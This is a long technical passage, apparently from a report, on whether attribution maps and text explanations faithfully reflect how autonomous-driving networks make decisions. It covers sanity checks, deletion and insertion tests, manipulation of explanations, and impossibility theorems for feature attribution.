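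Participants could spot these errors because the explanation didn't match the scene. A plausible but unfaithful explanation gives no such clue. If the car that brakes for a bridge's shadow reports debris in the lane, the safety driver takes the dark patch on the asphalt for debris and lets the car brake, although a vehicle is close behind. Without the explanation, the driver might have seen that the road was empty and pressed the accelerator. The explanation has raised the driver's trust in the car when that trust should have fallen, and the driver may well hesitate again at the next bridge.

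This gives manufacturers an incentive to train their text generators to describe the visible scene more accurately, even if that doesn't connect the text any more closely to the planner. Passengers would notice fewer errors, so a company could avoid the loss of trust that Kaufman and colleagues measured.

Vague wording would also help the company by making the car's errors harder to notice. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) contrasts vague explanations, which conceal some details, with specific ones that can expose the car's errors. "Slowing for a stopped lorry" is obviously wrong if there is no lorry, but "slowing for an obstacle" fits almost any road. Specific explanations are valuable to a safety driver because they can reveal such mistakes.

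### Passengers who cannot intervene

Many robotaxi passengers could do nothing with a faithful account of the planner, because they have no access to the controls. Knowing which activations led to the braking would not make them any safer. One view is that they need reassurance instead. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) give this view some support in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. They argue that how safe people feel in a fully automated car depends mainly on their trust in the system, because they have no control. An explanation that stops a passenger from panicking does some good even if it leaves out how the planner made its decision.

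The argument is fair but incomplete, because passengers still make decisions. They choose whether to get in, whether to let a child ride alone and, if the car has a button for stopping or calling support, whether to press it. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues themselves warn against trust that exceeds what a system can do. A passenger calmed by a false explanation may not press the button when they need to.

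A car can reassure its passenger without explaining what caused its actions. If it has correctly detected a pedestrian, showing the detection on a screen gives the passenger true information that they can check. The message "Braking because of the pedestrian" adds a claim about what made the planner brake, which the passenger doesn't need.

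## Do attribution maps reflect what the network has learned?

An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture, would mark the vehicle ahead without any access to the driving network. An attribution map that outlines the same vehicle therefore may not show what the network has learned, even though it looks convincing to passengers and most engineers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that an edge detector's output looked much like the maps from several popular attribution methods. Researchers therefore test these methods by changing the network, the image or the task and checking whether the map changes as it should.

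### Replacing what the network learned

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, until no learned parameters were left. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

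Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the first test because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the maps for a picture of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply by the pixel values and so copy the picture into the map. But the signs of the scores became random, and the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. An engineer looking at a single-colour heat map,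 which doesn't show the signs, would have noticed little change.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same failure in several more methods, including the versions of LRP that favour positive contributions, and explained why it happens. Suppose each layer passes 60% of a unit's relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to that unit's neighbour. Relevance that starts entirely on the left is split 60:40 after one layer, 52:48 after two and almost exactly 50:50 after five. Relevance that starts on the right ends up the same way, so the map no longer depends on where the relevance started. In a real network, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were nearly identical. A driving map with this flaw would look much the same whether the engineer wanted to explain braking or steering. The basic LRP rule avoids the problem because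 it lets negative contributions cancel positive ones.

Defenders of these methods have replied in two ways. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares each pixel's scores across all the possible labels and sets irrelevant pixels to zero. With this change, gradient × input and LRP pass the checks. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps like those from Guided Backpropagation represent the information in the image that the network used, not scores for individual pixels. If so, the maps would be useful for some purposes but would still mislead an engineer who reads them as scores.

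### What the randomisation check can miss

The outcome also depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing there, so a correct map highlights it. A random network that reacts to any pen stroke produces a similar map, so the similarity doesn't show that the attribution method is flawed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) uses tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from one group and ignore the object from the other. The random network's maps marked both photographs, while the trained network's maps marked only the espresso, with both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients.

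Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is mostly example maps compared by eye, and it does not overturn the failure on ordinary photographs. But the objection matters for driving because the road ahead fills the same part of nearly every frame, so maps from a random network and a trained one could both highlight it.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with how these checks compare maps. Researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how well local patterns of brightness match. Two maps of random noise have almost no patterns in common, so a method that outputs noise does very well on the check. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass the check.

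Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers barely react to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can react to it either, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong reactions in the lower layers also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size. According to a formula from Binder and colleagues, if the more active group raises the activation of a randomly weighted unit in the next layer, there is only a 3% chance that the quieter group raises it more.

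In one network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising a single layer barely changed the outputs, so a faithful map should barely have changed either. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation check only to see whether randomising the network changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

Some recent work has taken this advice, such as *Playing the network backward* (2026), which runs the check without SSIM. Many results still depend on the choice of measure, as *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows for a medical image classifier. After randomisation, the classifier's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests almost no change. Yet the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 11%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity stays high for any two smooth maps without negative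 values. In the braking example, RISE gave the brake lights 1 and the closing gap 0.95. If randomisation swapped the two scores, their order of importance would reverse, but the cosine similarity would still be 0.999.

### Deletion and insertion

Randomisation checks can expose a map that ignores the network, but they cannot confirm that the highlighted pixels matter. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests for that. The deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of their scores, highest first, and records the network's output after each step. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. For an image with d pixels, each test produces a curve, and its score is the area under the curve:

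Deletion = (1/d) Σₖ f(image without its top k pixels)

Insertion = (1/d) Σₖ f(blurred image with only the top k pixels restored)

A good map should have a low deletion score, because the output falls early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives an example in which the network recognises an albatross and the deletion score is 0.27, meaning that roughly 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer recognises the bird. The paper extends both tests to models that output a quantity, such as a planner that outputs an acceleration.

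For the braking score max(x₁, x₂), with the brake lights at 1 and the closing gap at 0.9, both tests give better marks to a map that ranks the brake lights first. Removing the brake lights first gives a deletion score of (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45, compared with 0.5 for removing the gap first, and lower is better. Restoring the brake lights first gives an insertion score of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, compared with 0.95 for restoring the gap first, and higher is better. But both tests use only the order of the features. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and RISE all rank the brake lights first, so they get the same marks even though they gave the gap scores of 0, 0.45 and 0.95. An engineer therefore cannot use these tests to decide which of the three scores to believe.

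### Why masked images mislead

A deletion test covers parts of a photograph with grey patches that the network never saw in training, so a drop in the output may come from losing the original pixels or from adding the patches. Petsiuk and colleagues themselves warned about this kind of problem. For example, if an insertion test restores an oval region on a plain background, the network may recognise a balloon. They started the insertion test from a blurred image to reduce the effect.

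Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) give a more troubling example in *Activation-Deactivation*. They searched for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a classifier's label when a fixed value covers the rest. For a photograph of an ibex, a kind of wild goat, they tried four different fill values. Each time, the classifier still labelled the image "ibex" although none of the remaining pixels belonged to the animal, so it was relying partly on the fill.

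Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the baseline, the fill that replaces deleted pixels. A developer could therefore pick a baseline that favours a preferred method. Networks also confidently recognised objects in images that contained only the baseline, so a fill that looks empty to a person may not be empty to the network.

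The problem arises even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one feature has weight 1 and value 0.1, and another has weight 0.5 and value 0.9. Setting each to zero lowers the output by 0.1 and 0.45 respectively, so the second feature matters more. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each, the output changes by 0.5 and 0.25 on average, and the first matters more. Picard and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion are the best methods with a zero baseline, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are the best with noise.

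The insertion ranking was much more stable, but this does not show that the insertion test measures faithfulness. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the network's normal range, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. Whatever the baseline, a method does well on insertion if it quickly brings the image back to something the network can handle.

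### Attempts to repair the tests

If the network has never seen images with holes, researchers can train it on some. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image and trains a new network on what is left. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels held information that the task needs. The paper trains five networks for each method and removal level, so comparing nine methods at five levels would take 225 training runs, which few companies would do with a driving model of 10 billion parameters.

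ROAR is also unreliable when one feature can substitute for another. If the software removes the brake lights from all the training images, the new network can learn to brake when the gap to the car ahead shrinks. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the brake lights appear not to matter, even though the original network relied on them. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) object more generally in *EvalAttAI* that retraining changes the model, so the test no longer evaluates the network that the map was meant to explain. The objection is decisive for a crash investigator, who needs to know about the network that was in the car.

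The shape of a hole can also reveal what was removed, so a network trained on images with bird-shaped holes can learn to predict "bird". In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) designed ROAD to avoid both this leak and ROAR's retraining. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which blurs the edges of the hole. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias towards blurry maps, so a method might improve its score just by smoothing its output.

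Another option is to fill the holes with realistic content from an image generator. Picard and colleagues object to this with a well-known example in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the winter scene. The same could happen with the car that brakes for a bridge's shadow. If the bridge is still in the image, the generator will probably put the shadow back, and the test will then wrongly indicate that the shadow had no influence.

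One proposal is to give each network its own baseline, an image found by searching for inputs that leave the network's second-to-last layer inactive. This baseline removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to normal images, but the search is not guaranteed to find the best such image.

Chanchal and colleagues switch off the activations that come from the unwanted region instead of altering the image. Their method needs access to the network's internals and works only for convolutional networks, and some influence still leaks across the region's border. The transformers used in driving VLAs can run without the tokens for some patches, which makes removal somewhat better defined.

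Nielsen and colleagues add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image, rather than removing parts of it, and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. Plain gradients did best, but the test was bound to favour them because, among very small changes of a given size, a step along the gradient by definition changes the output most.

### How methods rank in 2026

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compares nine attribution methods on four image classifiers. Its main measure is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. It also measures how much a map changes when slight noise is added to the image, and how much of the pixel ranking remains when the network's parameters are random.

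| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Sensitivity to noise (lower is better) | Rank correlation after randomisation | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.004 s |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.36 | −0.02 | 12.8 s |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.013 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 1.30 | 0.02 | 0.092 s |
| Plain gradient | 0.294 | 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.008 s |

Ra-NEM, the researchers' own method, is an explainer that has access to the classifier's internal activations and is trained directly to achieve good deletion and insertion scores. It is fast enough to produce a map in every planning cycle for networks of this size. It also had the best score across the networks as a whole, which is unsurprising because it was trained on that score.

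Ra-NEM's results are less consistent on individual networks. It came first on three of them but fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect that it falls short because it predicts what matters without testing it on the image, and they show cases where it marks the wrong area. They also measured the smallest share of the image that must be blacked out to change the classifier's answer. On ResNet50, this was 17% with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24% with RISE's and 31% with that of Integrated Gradients. But this measure also works by deleting pixels, so it has much the same weaknesses as the main one.

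The researchers repeated the comparison of Ra-NEM, RISE and Integrated Gradients on one of the classifiers, using noise, black and blur as the fill. The methods ranked in the same order each time, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur. This is compatible with the unstable rankings that Picard and colleagues found, because they compared many more methods, some of which presumably had similar scores.

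Results from segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on, are also mixed. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) deleted the top 20% of pixels inside an object and measured how far the network's confidence in that object fell. Maps made by masking one region at a time did best on this deletion test, partly because the maps and the test use the same operation. Maps made from gradients were faster to compute and more stable, and the broadest of them did best on the insertion test.

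Randomisation and deletion tests can also give conflicting results. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed gradients and Integrated Gradients when image regions were replaced with blurred copies, although the first group does badly on randomisation tests. Both results can be right. A map that highlights the object in every picture will usually mark pixels that matter, because most photographs have one object and most classifiers use it. The map will be wrong when the network relies on something else, which is when an engineer most needs it to be right. A high insertion score also does not show that the pixels affected the output through the same internal features as in the original image.

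### Tests with a known answer

Many studies check whether a map's highlights fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no reliable benefit from larger networks by this kind of measure. But the box marks what a person would consider important. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. A faithful map would score lower in this case because it would highlight the road, which is outside the box.

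Researchers can know what a network relies on only if they design the task to control it. Yona and Greenfeld did this with their paired photographs, since a network can name the espresso reliably only if it ignores the baboon. They also added random shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In the examples they show, both attribution methods marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

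*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a larger test of this kind. Its software draws cartoon birds from separate parts, such as beaks, wings and tails, and can draw the same bird again without one of them. The change in the network's output measures that part's importance, which researchers can compare with the importance the map assigns to it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on images like these. A driving simulator could offer the same control by rendering a scene with and without a vehicle. However, cartoons and simulated streets are simpler than photographs, and an attribution method that works on them may not work on a real road.

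Such tests are easier than an engineer's real task, because the researchers know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed this advantage in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in training data, such as a small tag or a blurred background that always went with a certain label, and confirmed that the networks relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not suspect it. The methods were ineffective, especially for shortcuts with no clear location, such as the blur. Attribution maps also sometimes highlighted these features when the network did not use them.

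A heat map can only mark places, so it has difficulty showing the effect of blur. Similarly, if a car brakes too often in low sun, the cause may be the colour or contrast of the whole image, and no region of the map will stand out. Even when the map marks the cause, the engineer has to recognise it. Someone who already suspects shadows may read a bright patch on the asphalt as a shadow, while someone else may think the car is responding to the road. The counterfactual images in Zablocki's experiment did help people find a flaw they had not been told about, perhaps because they showed a change that altered the decision and not just a place.

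### Different maps for the same decision

A map can also change while the decision stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images imperceptibly. The predicted label stayed the same, but the attribution maps changed drastically. The braking example shows how this can happen. With brake lights at 1 and the gap at 0.999, the gradient attributes the braking score entirely to the lights. Raising the gap to 1.001 changes the score by only 0.001, but the gradient now attributes it entirely to the gap.

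Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, altering images almost invisibly so that the map took on a shape they chose while the network's output stayed nearly constant. They traced the problem to the strong curvature of the network's output, which makes the slope change over very short distances, and found that smoothing the activation functions made the maps harder to manipulate. Sixt and colleagues also mention work by Viering in which small changes to the network itself altered the Grad-CAM maps.

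The unstable maps may be calculated correctly. The gradient gives the right slope at both points, but the slope at one point is a poor summary of why the car brakes. A developer should therefore compute maps for several neighbouring frames, or for copies of one frame with slight camera noise, and disregard any highlights that come and go while the plan stays the same. The noise measurements by Møller and colleagues suggest that this precaution matters more for gradients and Integrated Gradients than for RISE. Stability alone does not show that a map explains the decision. A map that always marks the centre of the image is perfectly stable, which is why *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) includes such a map as a control in its tests of attribution for video.

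A dishonest developer can manipulate the network instead of the image. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that used race to make decisions about people. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs that differ enough from real data for a simple detector to recognise them. When the detector recognised one, the classifier switched to a harmless rule, so the explanations described that rule while real people still got biased decisions.

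A driving company could in principle do the same with a planner, since an image with grey patches is easy to recognise. But it may not need to do this, because with 15 attribution methods and 11 baselines, about as many as Picard and colleagues tested, it could produce over a hundred maps or scores and publish the most flattering.

A regulator can make this kind of selection harder by fixing the method, the baseline and the comparison measure before any crash. Deliberate switching is harder to rule out, because investigators would have to test the car's network with scenes it cannot distinguish from ordinary driving, such as a recording with one vehicle carefully removed. If the edit leaves traces that a person overlooks but a network can detect, the planner could still respond differently than it would on the road.

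## What can attribution not determine, even in principle?

Attribution cannot answer some questions about a network, even if the developer is honest, the network is unaltered and the software computes every score exactly. Researchers have proved that two networks can have identical attribution scores and react in opposite ways to the same change. They have also proved that networks that behave identically on every real road can have completely different scores.

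### One score, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, studied methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those functions. In a model that adds up one function per feature, each feature's score then depends only on that feature's function.

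A network with a single feature is enough to show the problem. The feature is the darkness of a shadow on the road, from 0 (no shadow) to 1 (black), and the output is the planned braking in metres per second squared. In the scene to be explained, the darkness is 0.5.

| Darkness of the shadow | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, network A | 0 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Braking, network B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

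With "no shadow" as the baseline, any complete method must give the shadow a score of 3 − 0 = 3 in both networks. But if the shadow becomes slightly darker, network A brakes harder and network B brakes less. An engineer who sees only the score cannot tell which will happen. If the engineer predicts harder braking 70% of the time, the prediction is right 70% of the time for A and 30% for B. The two success rates always add to 100%, as they would if the engineer ignored the score and tossed a weighted coin.

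The general proof uses the same idea. The network can behave either way near the scene in question, and its output elsewhere can be bent until the score is the same. This also works when the baseline is an average over many reference inputs, as it usually is for SHAP, because changing the output at other shades changes the average. With several features, linearity allows the same adjustment for each one separately. The class of possible models only has to include functions with such bends. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition because they compute functions made of straight pieces.

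The theorem covers what engineers might want to learn from a map, such as which way to change a feature to get a different output, or whether a feature matters at all near the actual scene. For example, a network's braking output might reach 3 at a darkness of 0.3 and stay there until 0.7. The shadow would still score 3, although small changes to it would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues also found results near chance in experiments with trained networks, so the failure is not limited to functions built for a proof.

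They propose defining the question precisely and then testing the network directly. One run with a darkness of 0.6 distinguishes network A from network B. Harder questions need more runs. At 29 milliseconds per run, the time for Alpamayo-R1 without text, a question that needed 20,000 runs would take just under ten minutes to answer. That would be acceptable after a crash but far too slow during the drive.

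### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a score cannot guarantee the right answer for every network in a rich class. It leaves open whether scores are good evidence about a typical network. If most trained planners brake steadily harder as shadows darken, an engineer who assumes that a particular planner does so will usually be right, but the engineer's confidence comes from experience with planners rather than from the score.

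The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* similarly argues that explanation methods in general, like toasters, can be dangerous in one situation and still be worth having. To find out whether they do more good than harm, researchers would need a representative sample of real uses. This is a reasonable defence of using attribution maps to look for bugs, but it is less help to a crash investigator, who has one case and no way of knowing whether it is typical.

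Plain gradients and occlusion are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The gradient distinguishes the two networks above, since the slope at 0.5 is 6 for A and −10 for B. But *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradients by examining what an explanation adds to the prediction.

A user who knows a network's output for one scene can rule out every network that would have given a different output. An explanation rules out more networks. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if it also rules out some combination of outputs on other scenes that the known output left possible. They proved that a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the network's function is differentiable, because the function could have the reported slope at this scene and still give any output on a slightly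 different one.

SHAP values and most "anchors" are similarly uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An anchor is a rule, such as "the car brakes whenever the gap is under 10 metres", reported with the share of cases in which it holds. If that share is 95%, the exceptions could be anywhere, so the user cannot be certain of the output for any particular new scene. Collecting more explanations does not help, as long as their number is finite.

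Günther and colleagues still consider such explanations useful for exploring data and debugging, and do not think this makes them wrong, but they see a problem where people expect reliable conclusions. Their proofs are for tabular data, and they leave images to future work. The proofs also require an explanation to rule out functions with certainty. A user content to rule out functions that are merely improbable might learn something from many explanations, but how much is still an open question.

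### Adding the same amount to every logit

Attribution scores can differ even between networks that behave identically, unlike the networks in the results so far. A network that chooses between options, such as "brake" and "continue", computes a number called a logit for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Attribution software usually computes scores for the chosen option's logit, not its probability.

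Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every term in the softmax is multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels out. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function.

Suppose x₁ measures a shadow on the road, x₂ measures a billboard beside it, and both equal 1. In the original network, only the shadow affects the decision. The altered network adds g(x) = 5x₂ − 2x₁ to both logits.

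| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "brake" | 2x₁ | 5x₂ |
| Logit for "continue" | 0 | 5x₂ − 2x₁ |
| Values of the two logits | 2 and 0 | 5 and 3 |
| Probability of braking | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the "brake" logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of the probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

The two networks make the same decision with the same confidence in every scene, but a gradient map of the "brake" logit marks only the shadow for the original network and only the billboard for the altered one. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, the heat maps computed from logits tended to look the same for every class (one highlighted the upper left corner), while those computed from probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based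 Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could produce such a difference without anyone intending it.

Explaining the probability removes this freedom, but it makes the gradient very small when the network is confident. If the logits differed by 10 instead of 2, the shadow's gradient would shrink from 0.21 to 0.00009, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that slight noise from training can then dominate it. Engineers can avoid both problems by explaining the difference between two logits. In the example, the gradient of this difference is (2, 0) for both networks, however confident they are.

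Even so, two networks that behave almost identically can have very different gradients. Adding the ripple 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to an output changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 10. Srinivas and Fleuret use a similar ripple to show that gradients computed after the softmax can also be misleading.

It is puzzling that gradients often look sensible if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logits also capture what images of each class look like, as a side effect of training. When they trained a network to do this better, its gradient maps improved, although its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. A neat outline of a lorry in a gradient map might therefore reflect what lorries look like rather than what made the network choose "brake" over "continue".

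This ambiguity affects only some of a driving model's outputs. Alpamayo 1 produces its accelerations without a softmax, so there are no logits to shift. But its language decoder uses a softmax to choose each token, so an attribution map for a word in its reasoning could be misleading in this way.

### Directions that no real image takes

An image of 448 by 280 pixels contains 376,320 colour values. Almost any random combination of these values is visual noise, so real road scenes occupy only a thin region of the space of possible images. A few kinds of change, such as moving a lorry slightly closer or lowering the sun, turn one real scene into another. Most changes produce patterns that no working camera would record. Training determines how the network responds to real scenes, but it barely constrains how steeply the network's output changes in all those other directions.

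Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, for any classifier and any chosen picture, there is another classifier that gives the same output on all real data but whose gradient map closely resembles the picture. If real data can vary in d independent ways and an image has D values, the mean squared difference between the map and the picture is at most d/D, with scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If road scenes can vary in 1,000 independent ways and an image has 376,320 values, the difference would be at most 1,000/376,320, or about 0.003. The theorem also covers gradient × input and a version of LRP.

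In their simplest example, a bank decides on loans using a model that gives the applicant's gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equal 0.4 times income. It then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the model's score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so judging by the gradient, the bank seems to consider almost only finances.

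In experiments with small images, the researchers trained networks whose attribution maps showed the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. Such manipulation takes a dishonest developer, but in every network, the slopes in directions that lead to unrealistic images can vary with little effect on accuracy. In an honestly trained network, chance largely decides these slopes, which may be why gradient maps often look noisy.

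Anders and colleagues recommend removing the part of the gradient that points away from real data. In the bank example, this gives about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes with either version of the model. With photographs, someone first has to estimate which directions are realistic. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for images of just 32 by 32 pixels.

The discarded slopes still correctly describe how this network would respond to an unrealistic change, which dirt on a lens or a faulty sensor can cause. An engineer should remove them to study how the car reacts to ordinary traffic, but keep them to check what a damaged camera could do.

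SHAP has a related weakness, because it combines feature values that may never occur together. Günther and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two features that are always equal, that changing the model only where the features differ can give the required SHAP values without affecting any prediction on real data. If the software instead fills in removed features with realistic values, two networks that agree on all realistic inputs get the same scores. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* gives more general bounds on how much the scores from methods that remove features can change when the input or the model changes.

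### Equally accurate networks that use different features

Two networks can also be equally accurate while relying on different things. Suppose nearly every pedestrian crossing in the training data has both painted stripes and a sign. One network learns to slow down for the stripes and another for the sign, and they do equally well on the test drives. Correct attribution maps for the two will highlight different parts of the same image. At a crossing where the paint has worn away, only the network that relies on the sign will slow down.

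*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that, because of this, no ranking of features can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. A faithful ranking puts the stripes first for one network and the sign first for the other, so it is not stable. Calling the two features a tie is the only way to keep the ranking stable, but then it is not complete. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable in 68%.

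One proposal is to average SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and report ties. Training that many models would take a lot of computation, and the average would not describe the network in any particular car.

Networks trained on medical data show similar variation. *Signal or noise?* compares networks that classify heart recordings and differ only in the random seed used for training. All were accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of 0.52.

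This instability limits what attribution can reveal about the world. If a map highlights a crossing's stripes rather than its sign, that isn't evidence that the stripes indicate a crossing more reliably, because retraining might reverse the result. Even a stable map can mislead people. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical connection with what the model predicts but still receive high scores. For example, a network might measure the brightness of a lorry's brake lights, which includes reflected sunlight, and correct for the sunlight by subtracting the brightness of the sky. The sky then gets a large negative score, which correctly shows that the network uses it, but the sky's brightness alone doesn't indicate whether the lorry is braking.

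An investigator can still make claims about one fixed network. The car that crashed had a particular set of parameters, and whether that network relied on the stripes has a definite answer, even if another training run would have led to a different one. But that answer applies only until the company retrains the network, so an engineer who found that the car relied on the sign has to check again after an update.

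### What an engineer can still establish

The theorems show that an engineer cannot use scores at one scene to infer with certainty how a network behaves at others when nothing else limits how the network can behave. They do not affect claims about inputs the engineer has run. If the planned braking disappears when the engineer removes the shadow, that result is certain for this network and this edit, however complicated the network is.

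An engineer who knows a limit on how quickly the output can change can also draw conclusions about untested inputs. Suppose the car brakes whenever a certain score is positive, and a counterfactual shows that the score would be −0.4 if the shadow's darkness were 0.2. If the score can change by at most 4 per unit of darkness, it stays negative between 0.1 and 0.3, so the car would not brake for any shade in that range. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are informative under such a limit if the score is also reported. For a large driving network, it is difficult to find a limit that is both correct and small enough to be useful.

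Günther and colleagues also show that a counterfactual needs no such limit if it is the closest possible input with a different decision, because every closer input then leads to the original decision. The search methods used in practice find a nearby counterfactual but do not guarantee that it is the closest.

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee, but an engineer can obtain it for any network. Suppose the engineer draws 299 shades at random between 0.4 and 0.6, and the car brakes for all of them. If the car failed to brake for more than 1% of the shades in that range, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. The tests would take about nine seconds at 29 milliseconds each, but they would not cover darker shadows or other roads.

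## Do attributions follow the causal pathways inside the network?

Removing a shadow from the recorded images can show that the shadow caused the car to brake. But neither this test nor an attribution score for the shadow shows which units inside the network carried the effect to the brakes.

Two networks can use different internal pathways and still receive the same attributions. Suppose the input x is the darkness of a shadow on the road, and two internal units both copy it, so h₁ = x and h₂ = x. Suppose also that h₁ responds to stopped lorries and h₂ to tunnel entrances. One network computes its braking as y = h₁ and another as y = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂. Both outputs equal x for every shadow, so any method that depends only on inputs and outputs, such as gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion or Shapley values, must give the shadow the same score in both networks. Basic LRP works back through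 the units, but it gives the same score because the halves it sends through h₁ and h₂ in the second network add up again at the input.

The difference appears when someone changes a unit. The table shows the braking for x = 1 and includes a third network that also computes y = x.

| Network | Both units on | h₁ set to 0 | h₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = h₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
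| y = 3h₁ − 2h₂ | 1 | −2 | 3 |

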